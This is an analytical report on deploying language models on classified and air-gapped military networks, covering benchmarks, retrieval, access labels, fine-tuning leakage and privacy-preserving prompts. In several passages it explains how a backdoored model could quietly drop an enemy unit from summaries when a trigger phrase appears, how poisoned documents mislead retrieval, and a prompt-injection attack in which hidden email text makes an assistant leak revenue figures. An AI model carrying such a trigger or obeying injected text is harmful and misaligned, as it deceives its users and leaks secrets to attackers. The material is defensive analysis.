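EdgeRunner claims that its model matches GPT-5 on military tasks. It compared the two on four tests of its own, at three levels of reasoning effort. EdgeRunner's model was significantly better in three of the twelve comparisons and significantly worse in two. The other seven showed no significant difference, but small tests can miss large differences. On 142 questions about cyber operations, EdgeRunner's model made 39 per cent more errors than GPT-5 at medium effort, and the company counts this as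 a tie. It clearly lost on questions for combat medics at high effort, where it made 69 per cent more errors.

There are other reasons for caution. FitzGerald and colleagues published only relative error rates, so readers cannot tell how often either model was wrong. A third model marked the answers. The company keeps the questions secret on national security grounds, though US military staff may ask to audit them. The questions for three of the four tests came from an adapted version of the process that produced its model's training data. The company removed close duplicates, but its model may still have had an advantage. The model never significantly beat GPT-5 on the cyber test, which a former Army specialist wrote without AI.

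The speed measurements are more straightforward. FitzGerald and colleagues estimate that a typical question involves 10,890 tokens of input, including documents and earlier conversation, and 2,625 tokens of output, including the model's reasoning. At the speeds they measured for the original gpt-oss-20b, the waiting times would be as follows:

| Hardware | Input tokens per second | Output tokens per second | Time for a typical question |
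|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia RTX 5090 graphics card | 10,944 | 262 | 11 seconds |
| MacBook Pro (M4 Max) | 1,659 | 95 | 34 seconds |
| MacBook Air (M3) | 365 | 23 | 2 minutes 24 seconds |

A planner could accept these times, but a crew with one minute to identify an aircraft could not use the slowest laptop. Running the model locally also avoids per-query charges. The company estimates that cloud access would cost about $250 a year for a user who asks 25 ordinary questions each working day, and about $6,300 if each question starts an agent. Its comparison excludes the cost of the laptops and of the staff who maintain them.

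### What isolation costs

EdgeRunner's chief executive, Tyler Saltsman, argues in The Western Journal's *'More Dangerous Than Nuclear Weapons'* that armed forces should prefer small local models trained for military work to general models connected to the internet. He blames the strike on the school in Minab on an AI trained on old data, though a language model's role in the strike remains unproven. If old data was the problem, running models offline could make it worse, because an offline device gets new information only when someone loads it.

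An offline model also cannot search the web for recent news or newly discovered software flaws. Replacing the model takes longer than it would in a cloud. The engineering blog tianpan.co says the files are 10 to 400 GB and that staff move them on encrypted media or through a link that physically limits data to one direction. Copying 400 GB at 100 megabits per second takes about nine hours, so most of the delay probably comes from the security review that each new version needs. Hegseth's target of fielding the latest models within 30 days leaves little time for that review.

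Open-weight models are also weaker than the best closed ones. In May 2026 Epoch AI estimated that the most capable open-weight models had trailed the best closed models by an average of four months since January. The average gap was 8 points on its capabilities index, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) adds that the gap had widened slightly since October 2025.

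Four months is probably near the low end of estimates of how far open models lag behind closed ones. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports a gap of six to seven months in cyber capabilities in October 2026, and about seven months on a test of visual reasoning. *How far behind are open models* argues that the real gap is almost twice what public benchmarks show, which would make it nearly eight months rather than four. It also concedes that some outside companies may run the open models badly, which would make the models look weaker than they are. Interconnects, a newsletter on AI, points out that Epoch's index relies on simple, standard set-ups and leaves out the coding tools that the models were trained to use.

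All these estimates compare models that are already public, so any delay inside an organisation adds to the lag. Suppose an agency takes six months to approve and install the best open model, then replaces it once a year. Its users start about ten months behind the frontier and are 22 months behind just before the next replacement.

An official told Vincent that 20 minutes' work at home takes four hours on government systems. GenAI.mil already runs recent commercial models, and the official complained about its missing agents and connections, so neither isolation nor a weak model fully explains the difference. This is only one person's estimate, but it suggests that connecting an isolated model to the files and programs around it may save more time than replacing it with a slightly better one.

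### What an air gap does not keep out

A model on an air-gapped network has to be brought in from outside. LLNL's *LC LLM Model Download Decision Guide* advises staff to treat a model download like a software installation. Older PyTorch files are high risk because opening one can run hidden code. GGUF files, a common format for laptops, contain some content that the software interprets and an attacker could exploit. Safetensors files are low risk as long as the user doesn't let the software load extra code with them. The guide also tells staff to record the model's exact version and recommends running the model in a container that blocks outgoing internet traffic.

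These precautions protect the computer from the file, but they do not reveal what the model has learned. Whoever trained the model could have made it behave normally until a particular phrase appears, and then, for example, leave one enemy unit out of its summaries. Reading the parameters or running ordinary tests would probably not reveal this. A checksum can confirm that the file is the one the developer published, which helps only if the developer is honest. The air gap prevents the model from sending secrets to its maker, but the trigger phrase could still arrive in a document.

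An attacker can also poison documents without tampering with the model. Braga and colleagues warn that corrupted material can mislead a system that retrieves documents to answer questions. Livermore recommends lists of approved sources, digital signatures and checks on where each document came from. These measures work well for maintenance manuals but are harder to apply in intelligence, where analysts have to read captured papers and foreign websites that an adversary may have written to deceive them.

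An air gap does not stop an insider, who already has access. A disloyal analyst can ask a model to find and summarise the most valuable files instead of having to open them one by one. Livermore requires a review before anyone shares a self-hosted model with colleagues, because a shared service needs rules on who may log in, what they may see, and how long logs are kept.

Isolating a model does not make it more accurate either. Maiya lists hallucination and over-reliance among the risks of his own toolkit. The invented pressure figure given to the radar mechanic would be just as wrong on a top-secret network, and users there might trust it more.

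### Foreign weights and sovereign models

The Energy Department bans DeepSeek's products from its equipment and from any device that can reach its network, and Livermore's guide states that the ban includes the open weights. Banning DeepSeek's chatbot is easy to justify because it sends prompts to servers in China, but downloaded weights on an isolated server do not. The better argument for banning the weights is that nobody can rule out a hidden trigger in them, and a nuclear weapons laboratory has more to lose from one than most users.

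An agency that avoids Chinese models gives up some of the strongest open-weight models. In Epoch AI's table from May 2026, GPT-5.5 scored 158.2; Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, scored 151.6; and OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b, from August 2025, scored 140.8. Newer American open-weight models may have narrowed the gap with Kimi K2.6. A ban based on origin is also hard to apply consistently, since, as Livermore's guide notes, a permitted model may have been trained on the output of a banned one.

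For most countries, every leading model is foreign. Braga and colleagues suggest that Brazil's armed forces host open models such as the American Llama or the French Mistral on Brazilian servers. This would keep the data in the country and stop a supplier from switching the model off, but Brazil would still have to trust parameters that a foreign company had trained.

Bondarenko, Lushnei and colleagues (2025) argue in *Sovereign Large Language Models*, a report written with Ukraine in mind, that national models reduce dependence on foreign technology, protect data and work better in the local language. Brazil has set aside $200 million for a national model. Bulgaria's BgGPT did well on the country's school exams, especially against models of similar size, but school exams are weak evidence about military work. Some developers of national models also start from a foreign model such as Llama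 and train it further, and a hidden trigger in the original could survive that training.

A country that trains its own model from scratch avoids inheriting a trigger from someone else's weights, but its model will usually be weaker. Whether that is worthwhile depends on the use. A defence ministry could reasonably accept foreign weights for translating public documents but refuse them for target nomination, where one omission caused by a trigger could get people killed.

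## How can a model use restricted information it was never trained on?

An organisation that runs a model inside the protected boundary can put restricted documents in the prompt, connect the model to a search system that finds them, or train the model further on them. Prompting and search don't change the model's parameters, so software can still control which documents a user may draw on for each question. Training puts the information into the parameters, so anyone who can question the model may be able to extract it.

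### Putting the document in the prompt

The mechanic with the KR-40 radar can open the approved system, upload the coolant page of the manual and the bulletin that corrects it, and ask for the pressure. The software turns both files into text and adds them to the question. Because the prompt now contains "2.4 bar", the model is far more likely to give that figure than a guess based on other radars.

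The model's parameters do not change during the conversation, so they contain no trace of the manual afterwards, though the system's logs may contain all of it.

The method can only take a limited amount of text. Livermore's two-card system accepts 64,000 tokens, which is roughly 48,000 words of English, or about a hundred dense pages. A radar's full documentation can be much longer, so the mechanic has to know which pages matter. If he uploads the manual and forgets the bulletin, the model will probably answer 3.1 bar and quote the manual correctly. Uploading both doesn't guarantee the right answer. In WARBENCH, models given contradictory reports tended to rely on one and ignore the other.

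The mechanic already had the documents, so he learns no secrets this way. But the restricted information can reach other people, such as an administrator who can open the logs or a colleague who receives the answer without its markings.

### Letting software find the document

Retrieval automates the choice of pages.

1. Software splits every document into passages and stores each one with its source and access label.
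2. A smaller model converts each passage into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that passages with similar meanings get similar lists.
3. When a user asks a question, the software converts it in the same way and looks for the passages with the closest lists.
4. It puts the best few passages in the prompt, and the language model answers from them, ideally with citations.

A new bulletin becomes available as soon as someone adds it to the index, and deleting the old page removes it from all later searches. A citation also lets the mechanic open the source and check the figure.

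The News International's *Can AI protect classified data?* describes retrieval as a way to let a model use data without necessarily storing it. Retrieval does keep the data out of the model's parameters, but the index stores the passages, the prompt contains them while the model answers, and the logs may keep them for years. The index, prompts and logs therefore need the same protection as the original files.

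How much retrieval reduces hallucination depends on how often the search finds the right passage. Suppose it does so for 90 per cent of questions, and the model then answers correctly 97 per cent of the time. When the search fails, the model reports the failure half the time and otherwise makes up a wrong answer. Out of 1,000 questions, 873 get a right answer, 50 get a report that nothing was found, and 77 get a wrong answer. Raising the search's success rate to 98 per cent would cut the wrong answers to about 39 without any change to the language model.

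Military documents are hard to search this way. The coolant pages for the KR-40 and a sister model might differ in only a few numbers, so their embeddings would be almost the same and the search could return the wrong one. The answer would still cite a real page, and a mechanic in a hurry may not notice that it is about another radar.

### The access rule

A label has two parts, a level *ℓ* (unclassified, confidential, secret or top secret) and a set of compartments *C*, which may be empty. A user may read a document only if

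*ℓ*(user) ≥ *ℓ*(document) and *C*(document) ⊆ *C*(user).

The second condition means that the user holds every compartment the document belongs to. An answer that draws on *n* documents must carry at least the combined label

(max(*ℓ*₁, …, *ℓ*ₙ), *C*₁ ∪ … ∪ *C*ₙ),

which is the highest level among them together with all their compartments. A user satisfies this label exactly when he or she may read every one of the documents. The rule says "at least" because aggregation can make an answer more sensitive than any of its sources. David Bell and Leonard LaPadula worked out a mathematical model of such rules for the US Air Force in the 1970s. Real systems also need lists of approved people, since a label alone doesn't establish need-to-know.

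In an invented example, three users are interested in the same bridge. Ames, a logistics officer, has a secret clearance and no access to any compartment. Brandt and Cole are analysts with top-secret clearances. Brandt has access to HERON, a compartment for agent reports, and Cole has access to QUARTZ, a compartment for intercepts.

| Document | Content | Label | Ames | Brandt | Cole |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
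| Road survey | The bridge can carry 60 tonnes | Unclassified | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Convoy plan | The convoy crosses on Friday at noon | Secret | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Agent report | Enemy engineers have placed charges on the bridge | Top secret, HERON | No | Yes | No |
| Intercept | An order to blow up the bridge on Friday at noon | Top secret, QUARTZ | No | No | Yes |

Each of them asks whether the convoy can safely use the bridge.

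If the software removes forbidden documents before it searches, Ames gets an answer, labelled secret and based on the survey and the plan, that the bridge is strong enough. Brandt learns about the charges, and Cole learns about the order. The model never receives a passage that its user may not read, so no question can extract one. But Ames's answer leaves out the charges and the order, and relying on it could kill the convoy's drivers.

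The software should exclude forbidden documents before it searches. If it searched everything and then dropped the forbidden results, the agent report and the intercept might take the top places in Ames's search, and removing them would leave the model very little to answer from. Ames could also learn something about the restricted documents from how often results ran short.

If the software filters the finished answer instead, the model reads all four documents and writes that the convoy should take another route, because the enemy has mined the bridge and will destroy it at noon. A filter that deletes the restricted facts leaves "the convoy should take another route". That sentence contains no words from either secret report, but it reveals their conclusion. Under the rule, the whole answer is top secret with both compartments, so a strict filter has to withhold it from all three users.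 Even then, if Ames asks about ten bridges and the system blocks only one answer, the refusal tips him off that there is a threat to that bridge.

Filtering before retrieval protects secrecy better than checking the finished answer, but the check is still useful as a second barrier. For instance, it can catch a paragraph from the intercept that somebody copied into a file marked secret.

Neither filter solves Ames's problem. A notice that the answer rests only on documents he may read would at least stop him from taking the absence of a warning as proof of safety, and the system could attach it to every answer so that its presence reveals nothing. A better remedy, which predates computers, is for someone cleared for both compartments to write a warning that reveals no source, such as "do not use the bridge on Friday", and for an official with the authority to do so to release it at the secret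 level.

### When the answer goes to someone else

A model's answer can also reach people other than the user who asked for it. *Enterprise AI Must Enforce Participant-Aware Access Control* (Bhatt, Rajore and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack on an email assistant that uses retrieval. Bob sends Alice a message asking her to suggest a day to meet. He adds hidden text telling the assistant to look up a project's revenue in millions and propose that day of the month. When Alice asks for a reply, the assistant finds a revenue of $7 million in her files and drafts a message proposing 7 May. Alice sees nothing wrong and sends it, which reveals the revenue to Bob.

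Alice was allowed to read the revenue figure, so a check on her permissions alone would not have stopped the attack, and an output filter would have found no figure to remove. Bhatt and colleagues conclude that the software must check every recipient's access to a passage before giving it to the model. They would also let a person who reviews the draft consent to sharing the material. With classified documents, an officer usually has no authority to waive a reader's lack of clearance, so the software should leave the passage out.

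The argument depends on correct permission lists, and the paper acknowledges that lists can be wrong and that access changes when people leave or join. When the lists are correct and current, the argument is convincing, because a passage that never reaches the model cannot leak through its answer, while detecting hidden instructions works only some of the time.

### Training on restricted documents

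Fine-tuning continues a model's training on a chosen set of data. To make EdgeRunner 20B, FitzGerald and colleagues had one language model summarise each military document. A second wrote questions and answers from the document's sections, using the summary as context, and a third accepted, repaired or discarded each pair. They trained OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b on the resulting 1.6 million records in ten passes. No person reviewed the records one by one, so any mistake the third model missed went into the training data.

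A fine-tuned model can learn an organisation's vocabulary and procedures. It needs less text in each prompt and can answer questions when a search would have missed the right page. Bhatt and colleagues work at Microsoft, which sells a fine-tuning service. They consider fine-tuning more effective than retrieval for giving a model knowledge of a field, and would use retrieval as a supplement.

EdgeRunner compares its model with GPT-5, but its main military results omit the two comparisons a buyer would most want. One is with gpt-oss-20b before training, which would show how much the 1.6 million records contributed. The other is with an untrained model that has the right manual page in its prompt. EdgeRunner's product uses retrieval alongside the fine-tuned model, which suggests that the company doesn't regard training as a replacement for retrieval.

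The company did more than 40 training runs, which show more about what can go wrong. Two runs differed only in the learning rate, which controls how far each round of training moves the parameters. The model trained at ten times the rate made about 4.6 times as many errors on combat-arms questions. With the final settings, the model did not do significantly worse than the original in 17 of 18 comparisons on general tests. The exception was school-level maths at low reasoning effort, where it made 29 per cent more errors.

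FitzGerald and colleagues recommend five to ten passes through the data. But on the largest military test, their run with eight passes and an otherwise identical run with one had error rates within 2 per cent of each other. With restricted data, the number of passes affects security as well as cost, because repetition makes a model more likely to memorise text. If seven further passes bring almost no benefit, an organisation should consider carefully whether to make them.

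Some errors are harder to fix when a model has learned them in training than when it retrieves them from an index. The old KR-40 pressure of 3.1 bar might appear in dozens of training records and the correction to 2.4 bar in only one. Nobody can delete the old figure from the model's parameters the way they could delete a page from an index. The model also cannot reliably cite the record behind an answer, so the mechanic has less to check the answer against.

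### What a trained model can give away

According to Bhatt and colleagues, earlier studies found more memorisation in larger models and in models with larger training sets. They say a model can also disclose a restricted document by paraphrasing it, and that this can happen in ordinary use, without an attack.

They don't report how often a fine-tuned model leaks. The rate would depend on the model, the data, the number of training passes and how hard someone tried to extract the data. Even a low rate could matter. If 1 answer in 10,000 disclosed something the user wasn't cleared for, a classified network with 20,000 queries a day would average two disclosures a day. A user who read an agent's name in an answer might not be able to tell whether the model had memorised the name or made it up.

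The usual defences reduce this risk but do not eliminate it. Deleting duplicate passages makes memorisation less likely. Removing names protects individuals but leaves the other sensitive details of a war plan in place. An output filter can look for codewords, but it cannot determine whether an answer came from a document the user is not allowed to read.

Differential privacy sets a mathematical limit on the effect of any one training record. In its basic form, adding or removing a record can change the probability of any outcome by at most a factor of exp(*ε*), so a smaller *ε* gives more protection. For a group of *k* records, the limit becomes exp(*kε*). With *ε* = 0.5, the limit is about 1.6 for one record, but for 20 records describing the same operation it is exp(10), or about 22,000, which gives almost no protection. Developers can lower *ε* by adding more random noise during training,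 but Bhatt and colleagues expect the model to become too poor to use before large groups of related records are safe.

The access rule is stricter. A model trained on all four documents about the bridge carries their combined label, top secret with HERON and QUARTZ. Ames, Brandt and Cole each lack at least one of those compartments, so none of them may use the model.

Bhatt and colleagues reach the same conclusion for companies. A user may have access to a fine-tuned model only if they are allowed to read every document in its training set. The organisation must therefore choose a group of users and a set of documents that everyone in the group may read in full. One way is to maximise the number of user–document pairs. In the bridge example, the best choice by this measure is all three users with the survey and the plan, which makes six pairs. The model would then have no information about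 the explosives, because adding the agent report would leave Brandt as the only user, with three pairs.

Finding the best combination in a large organisation takes too much computing, so Microsoft's method starts from permission lists already in use and extends them where it can. The method still leaves a trade-off between sharing a model widely and training it on the documents that matter. According to The News International, Emily Harding of the Center for Strategic and International Studies describes a similar trade-off, in which too much data creates a security risk and too little makes the tool less useful.

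### Can one model keep its users apart?

Training a separate model for each combination of compartments would satisfy the rule, but ten compartments allow 1,024 combinations at the top-secret level alone, so researchers have looked for methods that require less training.

One approach leaves the main model unchanged and trains small sets of extra parameters, called adapters, on different bodies of restricted data. *Role-Aware Language Models for Secure and Contextualized Access Control in Organizations* (2025) describes AdapterSwap, which has an adapter for each access level and combines the permitted ones when a user asks a question. Ordinary software can choose the adapters, so Ames's questions would never run through parameters trained on HERON reports. Ten compartments would need ten adapters rather than 1,024 models, although someone would have to test whether the combinations give good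 answers. *Permit* (2026) argues that such methods are hard to scale when permissions are detailed and hierarchical.

*DOMBA* (2024) trains two models on different parts of the restricted data and combines their predictions so that the lower probability limits the result. Suppose one model has seen a secret place name and gives it a 90 per cent chance of being the next word, while the other has not and gives it 0.1 per cent. A plain average would be about 45 per cent, but DOMBA's average stays much closer to the lower figure. The method blocks a secret only if just one of the models has learned it, so DOMBA assigns access levels that share secrets to the same model. It presumably also suppresses those secrets for people who are entitled to them, which makes it better suited to teaching a model a staff's writing style than to answering Cole's question about the bridge.

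A third line of research keeps all the restricted knowledge in one model and tries to control its output. The simplest version states the user's role in the prompt and tells the model to refuse requests that the role doesn't permit. *Role-Conditioned Refusals* (2025) compares this with a separate checking step and with fine-tuning, using database questions. It also criticises earlier work on role-aware models for relying on small, simplified datasets. *Activation-Space Anchored Access Control for Multi-Class Permission Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) uses a model's activations, the numbers it computes between input and output. For the same question, these fall into separate regions depending on the user's permission class, which the method uses to control the answer without retraining.

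These techniques could reduce accidental disclosures among people who are all cleared for the material, but they do not lower the model's label, because the secrets are still in its parameters. The separation depends on the model behaving as intended every time, even when someone is trying to make it fail. Until a developer can show that it always does, a security officer should treat the model as if every user could read everything in it.

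### The plan to train on classified data

In March 2026, MIT Technology Review reported that the Pentagon was discussing secure environments in which AI companies could train military versions of their models on classified data. Until then, according to The Decoder's *Pentagon plans to let AI companies train models on classified data*, models had used such data only to answer questions. A copy of a model would be trained in an accredited data centre on material such as surveillance reports and battlefield assessments. The Pentagon would still own the data, and company staff would see it only in rare cases and with a clearance. Officials wanted to test the approach first on unclassified data, such as commercial satellite images.

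Keeping a separate copy keeps the secrets out of the company's public products, as long as the trained parameters never return to the company. It doesn't stop military users from seeing secrets they aren't cleared for. Aalok Mehta, director of the Wadhwani AI Center, raised this objection in the original article, according to a Greek summary in myportal.gr's *Πεντάγωνο*. Under the access rule, the department would have to restrict each model to people cleared for all its training data, or leave out the most tightly held reports.

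The planned training on classified data does not appear to have begun. As of September the department was still seeking money from Congress for the data centres it would need, and there seem to be no public reports since then that training has started.

The department's switch away from Anthropic's models is another reason to be cautious about fine-tuning. Fine-tuning is specific to one model's parameters, so the department would have to repeat it for each replacement, whereas it could reuse an index of documents with little change. Repeating the work would make Hegseth's 30-day target for new models harder to meet. For facts that change, retrieval is also better for accuracy and secrecy. Training makes more sense for stable matters such as terminology and report formats, much of which is unclassified.

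### Who answers for a wrong label?

Every safeguard based on labels depends on the labels being right. If someone marks the intercept as merely secret, the filter will show it to everyone with a secret clearance, including Ames. The filter will also withhold the road survey from Ames if someone marks it top secret, so Ames won't find out what the bridge can carry.

The Pentagon now wants AI to help assign the labels. On 5 October 2026, Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered a pilot of the Automated Classification Management Environment (ACME), a set of AI-aided tools from the Air Force. ExecutiveGov's *Steve Feinberg Issues DOW Memo on AI Classification Pilot* reports that the secretary of the Air Force must deploy it on a small scale within 180 days, by 3 April 2027. In late November, Federal News Network's *DoD rolls out new system to improve classified information handling* (2026)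 described ACME as rolling out. *Pentagon launches pilot program that will use AI to manage sensitive information* (Lawrence, 2026) reports that the Pentagon did not immediately say which models the pilot would use when asked.

There is a strong case for changing how the Air Force classifies information. In an August notice cited by Lawrence, the Air Force said that hundreds of officials classify information with outdated programs, make many errors and often classify too much. It also estimated the department's backlog at roughly 140 million paper pages. At one minute a page, reading them would take about 2.3 million hours, or a full year's work for more than 1,100 people. Companies had only a week to respond to the notice. Intelligence Community News' *Air Force posts ACME RFI* adds that the notice's purpose is to share data faster for joint command and control.

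Josh Wallin of the Center for a New American Security told Lawrence that automation could correct both over- and under-classification, and that most information isn't sensitive enough for a mistake to matter much. But he warned that AI could misclassify documents faster than people do, that information might reach adversaries through allies with weaker security, and that quicker declassification could let an adversary piece together a secret from harmless parts. If a tool mislabelled 1 per cent of the backlog, that would be 1.4 million pages.

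Responsibility depends on which kind of decision the tool makes. The federal rules, in the eCFR, treat original and derivative classification separately. An original decision establishes for the first time that information needs protection. A derivative decision applies an existing marking to a new document, as when an analyst summarises a secret report. Software can help a great deal with derivative marking because it can compare the new document with a source or a guide. An original decision requires a judgement about how much harm disclosure would do, and there is often nothing to compare it with.

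By law, only people can make original classification decisions. A presidential memorandum in the Federal Register (2010) limits the authority to "individuals or positions" with a demonstrable and continuing need for it, so an official must still make or adopt any decision a program proposes. Feinberg's memo leaves the official's role unclear, since a successful ACME would become the "single, digital authoritative reference" for all original classification decisions. This could mean a register of decisions officials have made, with an official responsible for each entry, or a system that proposes decisions for officials to approve in bulk. As reported, the memo makes the under secretary for intelligence and security responsible for overseeing the effort, but that is not the same as being accountable for a wrong mark on a particular page.

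An older proposal shows how easily the responsibility could become nominal. *Transforming the Security Classification System*, by the Public Interest Declassification Board, proposes an automated tool that suggests a classification level as an official writes. Security staff would review only the cases where the official disagrees, although automation bias makes wrong suggestions most likely to be missed where the official agrees. Obama's classification order, which still governs the system, provides for sanctions against officials who negligently disclose classified information. But an official who accepted a plausible suggestion from an approved tool, with thousands more to check, would have a reasonable defence against a charge of negligence.

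The pilot could avoid much of this if the system recorded, for every marking, what the tool suggested, which rule or guide it relied on, and who accepted it. Reviewers would then need to recheck a random sample of the accepted suggestions without seeing the tool's answer, and correct every index and summary that inherited a wrong label. The person who accepted a marking should be responsible for it if the department gave them enough time to read the page; otherwise, the responsibility belongs to whoever set the pace of work.

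## How can an outside model be used without giving it controlled information?

An outside model can help with restricted work if the question contains no controlled information and someone adds the restricted facts to the answer inside the restricted environment. This works for requests for a formula, a procedure or a document layout. It fails when the answer depends on the restricted facts. Even with every name removed, a question can reveal who is asking and why.

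### Four ways to write the question

The simplest way is to ask the model for a general method without describing the specific case. Little can leak, but the answer is also general, like the range of pressures the commercial chatbot gave the radar mechanic.

A user can also keep the original wording but replace names and values with placeholders. *BodhiPromptShield* (2026) describes three kinds. A typed label such as PERSON_1 shows the type of information removed, a vaguer description might replace an address with "a residential address in a major city", and an opaque code hides even the type. A placeholder that keeps more meaning gives the model more to work with but also reveals more to anyone reading the prompt.

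Software inside the boundary keeps a table that links each placeholder to the original it replaced, and this table needs the same protection as the data. *PromptGraph* (Gu, Wan and colleagues, 2026) proposes a system in which the software restores a placeholder only if its tag matches an entry in the table and passes further checks. A tag that the outside model has altered or invented stays unresolved.

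*Prεεmpt* (2025) describes encrypting a value as another value in the same format, so that one valid date becomes another. The text still reads naturally, but a date encrypted under the same key always gives the same result, so an observer could tell that two prompts concern the same day. The method suits serial numbers better than quantities, because calculations on an encrypted quantity give wrong results.

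A third option is to give the model a case of the same form in which every fact is made up. The model can then work through a complete solution for the user to imitate. The user should invent the numbers rather than alter the real ones, since doubling every real figure, for example, would preserve their ratios.

Finally, a local model can rewrite the real request as a safe question for the outside model, then combine the reply with the restricted details. Researchers call this privacy-conscious delegation. It requires a connection between the two models, which an air-gapped network doesn't have. On such a network, a person has to move the question out by controlled transfer, or write it from memory on an unclassified computer, where no filter can compare it with the secret original.

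### Spare pumps for six radars

Suppose an officer is sending six KR-40s, the fictitious radar from the earlier example, to Sorrel Island on 9 May for 90 days. Each radar has one coolant pump, which fails about once in 180 days, and no supply ship will visit. She wants to know how many spare pumps to pack so that the chance of running out is below 5 per cent. The radar's name, the number of radars, the place, the date and the failure rate are all controlled.

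In her safe prompt, a company takes *N* identical machines to a remote site for *T* days. Each machine has one pump, which fails on average once every *M* days. She asks how many spare pumps the company needs to keep the chance of running out below *p*, and requests a formula and steps for a spreadsheet.

The outside model returns a template. The expected number of failures is

*μ* = *N* × *T* ÷ *M*.

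If pumps fail independently and at a steady rate, the chance of exactly *k* failures is

e^(−*μ*) × *μ*^*k* ÷ *k*!

The user adds up these chances from *k* = 0 until the total exceeds 1 − *p*. The last *k* in the sum is the number of spares to take.

The officer then enters her own figures back inside the boundary. The expected number of failures is 6 × 90 ÷ 180 = 3. Five spares have a 91.6 per cent chance of being enough and six have a 96.6 per cent chance, so she packs six. Packing three would have left a 35 per cent chance of running out.

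Someone who knows the radar still has to check the template's assumptions. The formula assumes that failures are independent, but the KR-40's old pressure setting burst seals, so a crew that used that setting on all six radars might lose several pumps in one week. The outside model could not have accounted for the seal problem without being given the radar's identity.

If she had instead used an invented case, with four drilling rigs running for 60 days and each failing every 120 days on average, the outside model would have calculated that five spares were enough. She would then have had to repeat the steps with the real figures, because five spares would have left her with an 8.4 per cent chance of running out.

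| Way of asking | What goes outside | What an observer could still infer |
|---|---|---|
| General method | A question about spares for a site without resupply | Someone is preparing to work somewhere remote |
| Placeholders | Her own sentences, with tags for the radar, figures, place and date | A group of liquid-cooled machines is about to move, and its pumps are a worry |
| Invented case | Drilling rigs and made-up figures | An interest in spare pumps |
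| Local delegation | Whatever the local model writes | Any detail that the local model left in |

If the prompt comes from a defence contractor's account, the observer can also guess that the machines are military.

### How well does automatic delegation work?

The best-known early system is *PAPILLON* (Li, Raghuram and colleagues, 2024). The researchers collected 901 real chatbot queries that contained personal details and used 237 of them for the main test. The local model was Llama 3.1, with 8 billion parameters, and the outside model was OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini. Another model judged whether each final answer was at least as good as the user's original answer from ChatGPT or GPT-4.

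| Set-up | Answers at least as good | Private details sent outside |
|---|---|---|
| Outside model, full question | 88.2% | 100% |
| PAPILLON | 85.5% | 7.5% |
| Local model alone | 81.5% | None |
| Outside model, redacted question | 77.2% | None |

Sending a redacted question to an outside model gave worse results than using the local model alone. PAPILLON did better than the local model, but by only 4 percentage points, or nine or ten of the 237 queries. That is a small gap, given that the judge agreed with people only 65 to 71 per cent of the time. PAPILLON also sent about one private detail in 13 to the outside model. Some of its rewritten prompts were too vague to be useful, and one asked about cheap transport when the user had wanted an email rewritten.

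Later systems improved on these figures a little. The system in *Privacy-R1* (Hui, Dong and colleagues, 2025) splits a request into sentences and decides whether to send each one out or process it locally. With the same two models, it kept quality on 86.1 per cent of queries and leaked 4.5 per cent of the private details. *Privacy-R1* reports 71.8 per cent for the local model alone, against 81.5 per cent in PAPILLON, which makes delegation look far more valuable. But its scores for four local models working alone are identical to PAPILLON's scores for the whole pipeline before tuning, so they may not measure the local models alone.

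Hui and colleagues' experiments on medical questions also show that a low average leak rate can hide large leaks in individual queries. In one version, 16.2 per cent of queries exposed more than four-fifths of their private details. Penalising large leaks more heavily during training cut that to 1.1 per cent, at about the same quality. A stricter setting reduced average leakage from 12.0 to 1.2 per cent, but quality fell from 88.4 to 79.2 per cent. Hui and colleagues advise against using the system where someone needs a complete guarantee. Controlled information requires one, because a single restricted detail can make a prompt an unauthorised disclosure.

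Huang, Cao and Yang (2026), in *Need to Know*, start from what the task requires. A peanut allergy belongs in a question about snacks for a hike, for instance, but not in a request for a program that renames files. They trained a small model to apply this test and tried it on medical exam questions. With Llama 3.1 as the local model, accuracy was as follows:

- 60.7 per cent for the local model alone
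- 49.2 per cent with PAPILLON
- 66.7 per cent with their own rewriter
- 79.5 per cent for the outside model with the full question.

Their rewriter recovered about a third of what the local model lacked, while PAPILLON's prompts made the local model perform worse than it did with no outside help. Rewriters can also add sensitive details. Huang and colleagues report that 7.2 per cent of rewritten questions contained one that the original did not entail, such as a pet Chihuahua in a question about a child who had suddenly turned pale.

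None of these tests used military documents, and the systems look mainly for personal details. A filter designed to remove names and phone numbers would not be expected to remove "2.4 bar", although that is the controlled detail for the KR-40. The local models tested are also old. An outside model adds less to a better local model, so there is less reason to accept any leakage. For CUI, people with access to GenAI.mil can already ask a leading commercial model the real question. Careful outside prompting is more useful to contractors without that access and to staff on classified networks where the installed model is out of date.

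### Why removing names is not enough

Context can reveal what a placeholder hides. Gu and colleagues simulated an attacker who sees only the sanitised prompt and the reply. After a program had masked names, numbers and other recognisable patterns, the attacker recovered the exact hidden value in about 9 per cent of cases but inferred the kind of sensitive fact in about 70 per cent. Their own method, which also hides revealing context, cut these rates to about 5 and 35 per cent. It also reduced usefulness somewhat, and with Llama only 24.8 per cent of answers to medical exam questions were correct, about the rate expected from guessing among four options.

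The simulated attacker also had no records about the user. A foreign intelligence service would have plenty, including satellite images, shipping notices and job advertisements.

Huang and colleagues also had a language model check the rewrites from four systems, including their own, for details copied word for word, paraphrased details, facts that a reader could infer, and combinations of clues that could identify someone. Depending on the system, 68 to 86 per cent of the rewrites had at least one of these leaks. Half of PAPILLON's rewrites kept an identifying combination, about three times as many as kept a detail word for word. The exact rates depend on which model does the checking.

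Li, Yu and Hirschberg (2026), in *Beyond Direct Identifiers*, measure this risk by estimating *k*, the number of people who fit a description. They multiply the size of the population by the share with each trait, given the traits already counted. The same arithmetic works for military units. Suppose an army has 400 battalions, a tenth of them are artillery, an eighth of those use a particular gun, and a fifth of those are moving this month. Then

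*k* = 400 × 1/10 × 1/8 × 1/5 = 1.

A prompt that mentions the gun and the move has identified the battalion without naming it.

When *k* was added to the score used to tune PAPILLON's prompts and explicit leaks were left out, quality with the 8-billion-parameter Llama rose from 74.7 to 82.8 per cent, but the share of private details leaked also rose, from 24.9 to 35.8 per cent. The 3-billion-parameter version leaked less than before, so the effect varies by model. An organisation that tunes a filter should therefore score every kind of leak it cares about and test the exact model it will use.

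Small risks also add up across prompts. By the simpler test that Huang and colleagues used, 8 per cent of their rewriter's general prompts still contained an unnecessary sensitive detail. If that rate applied independently to each of 30 prompts about one project, the chance of at least one such detail getting out would be

1 − 0.92³⁰ ≈ 92 per cent.

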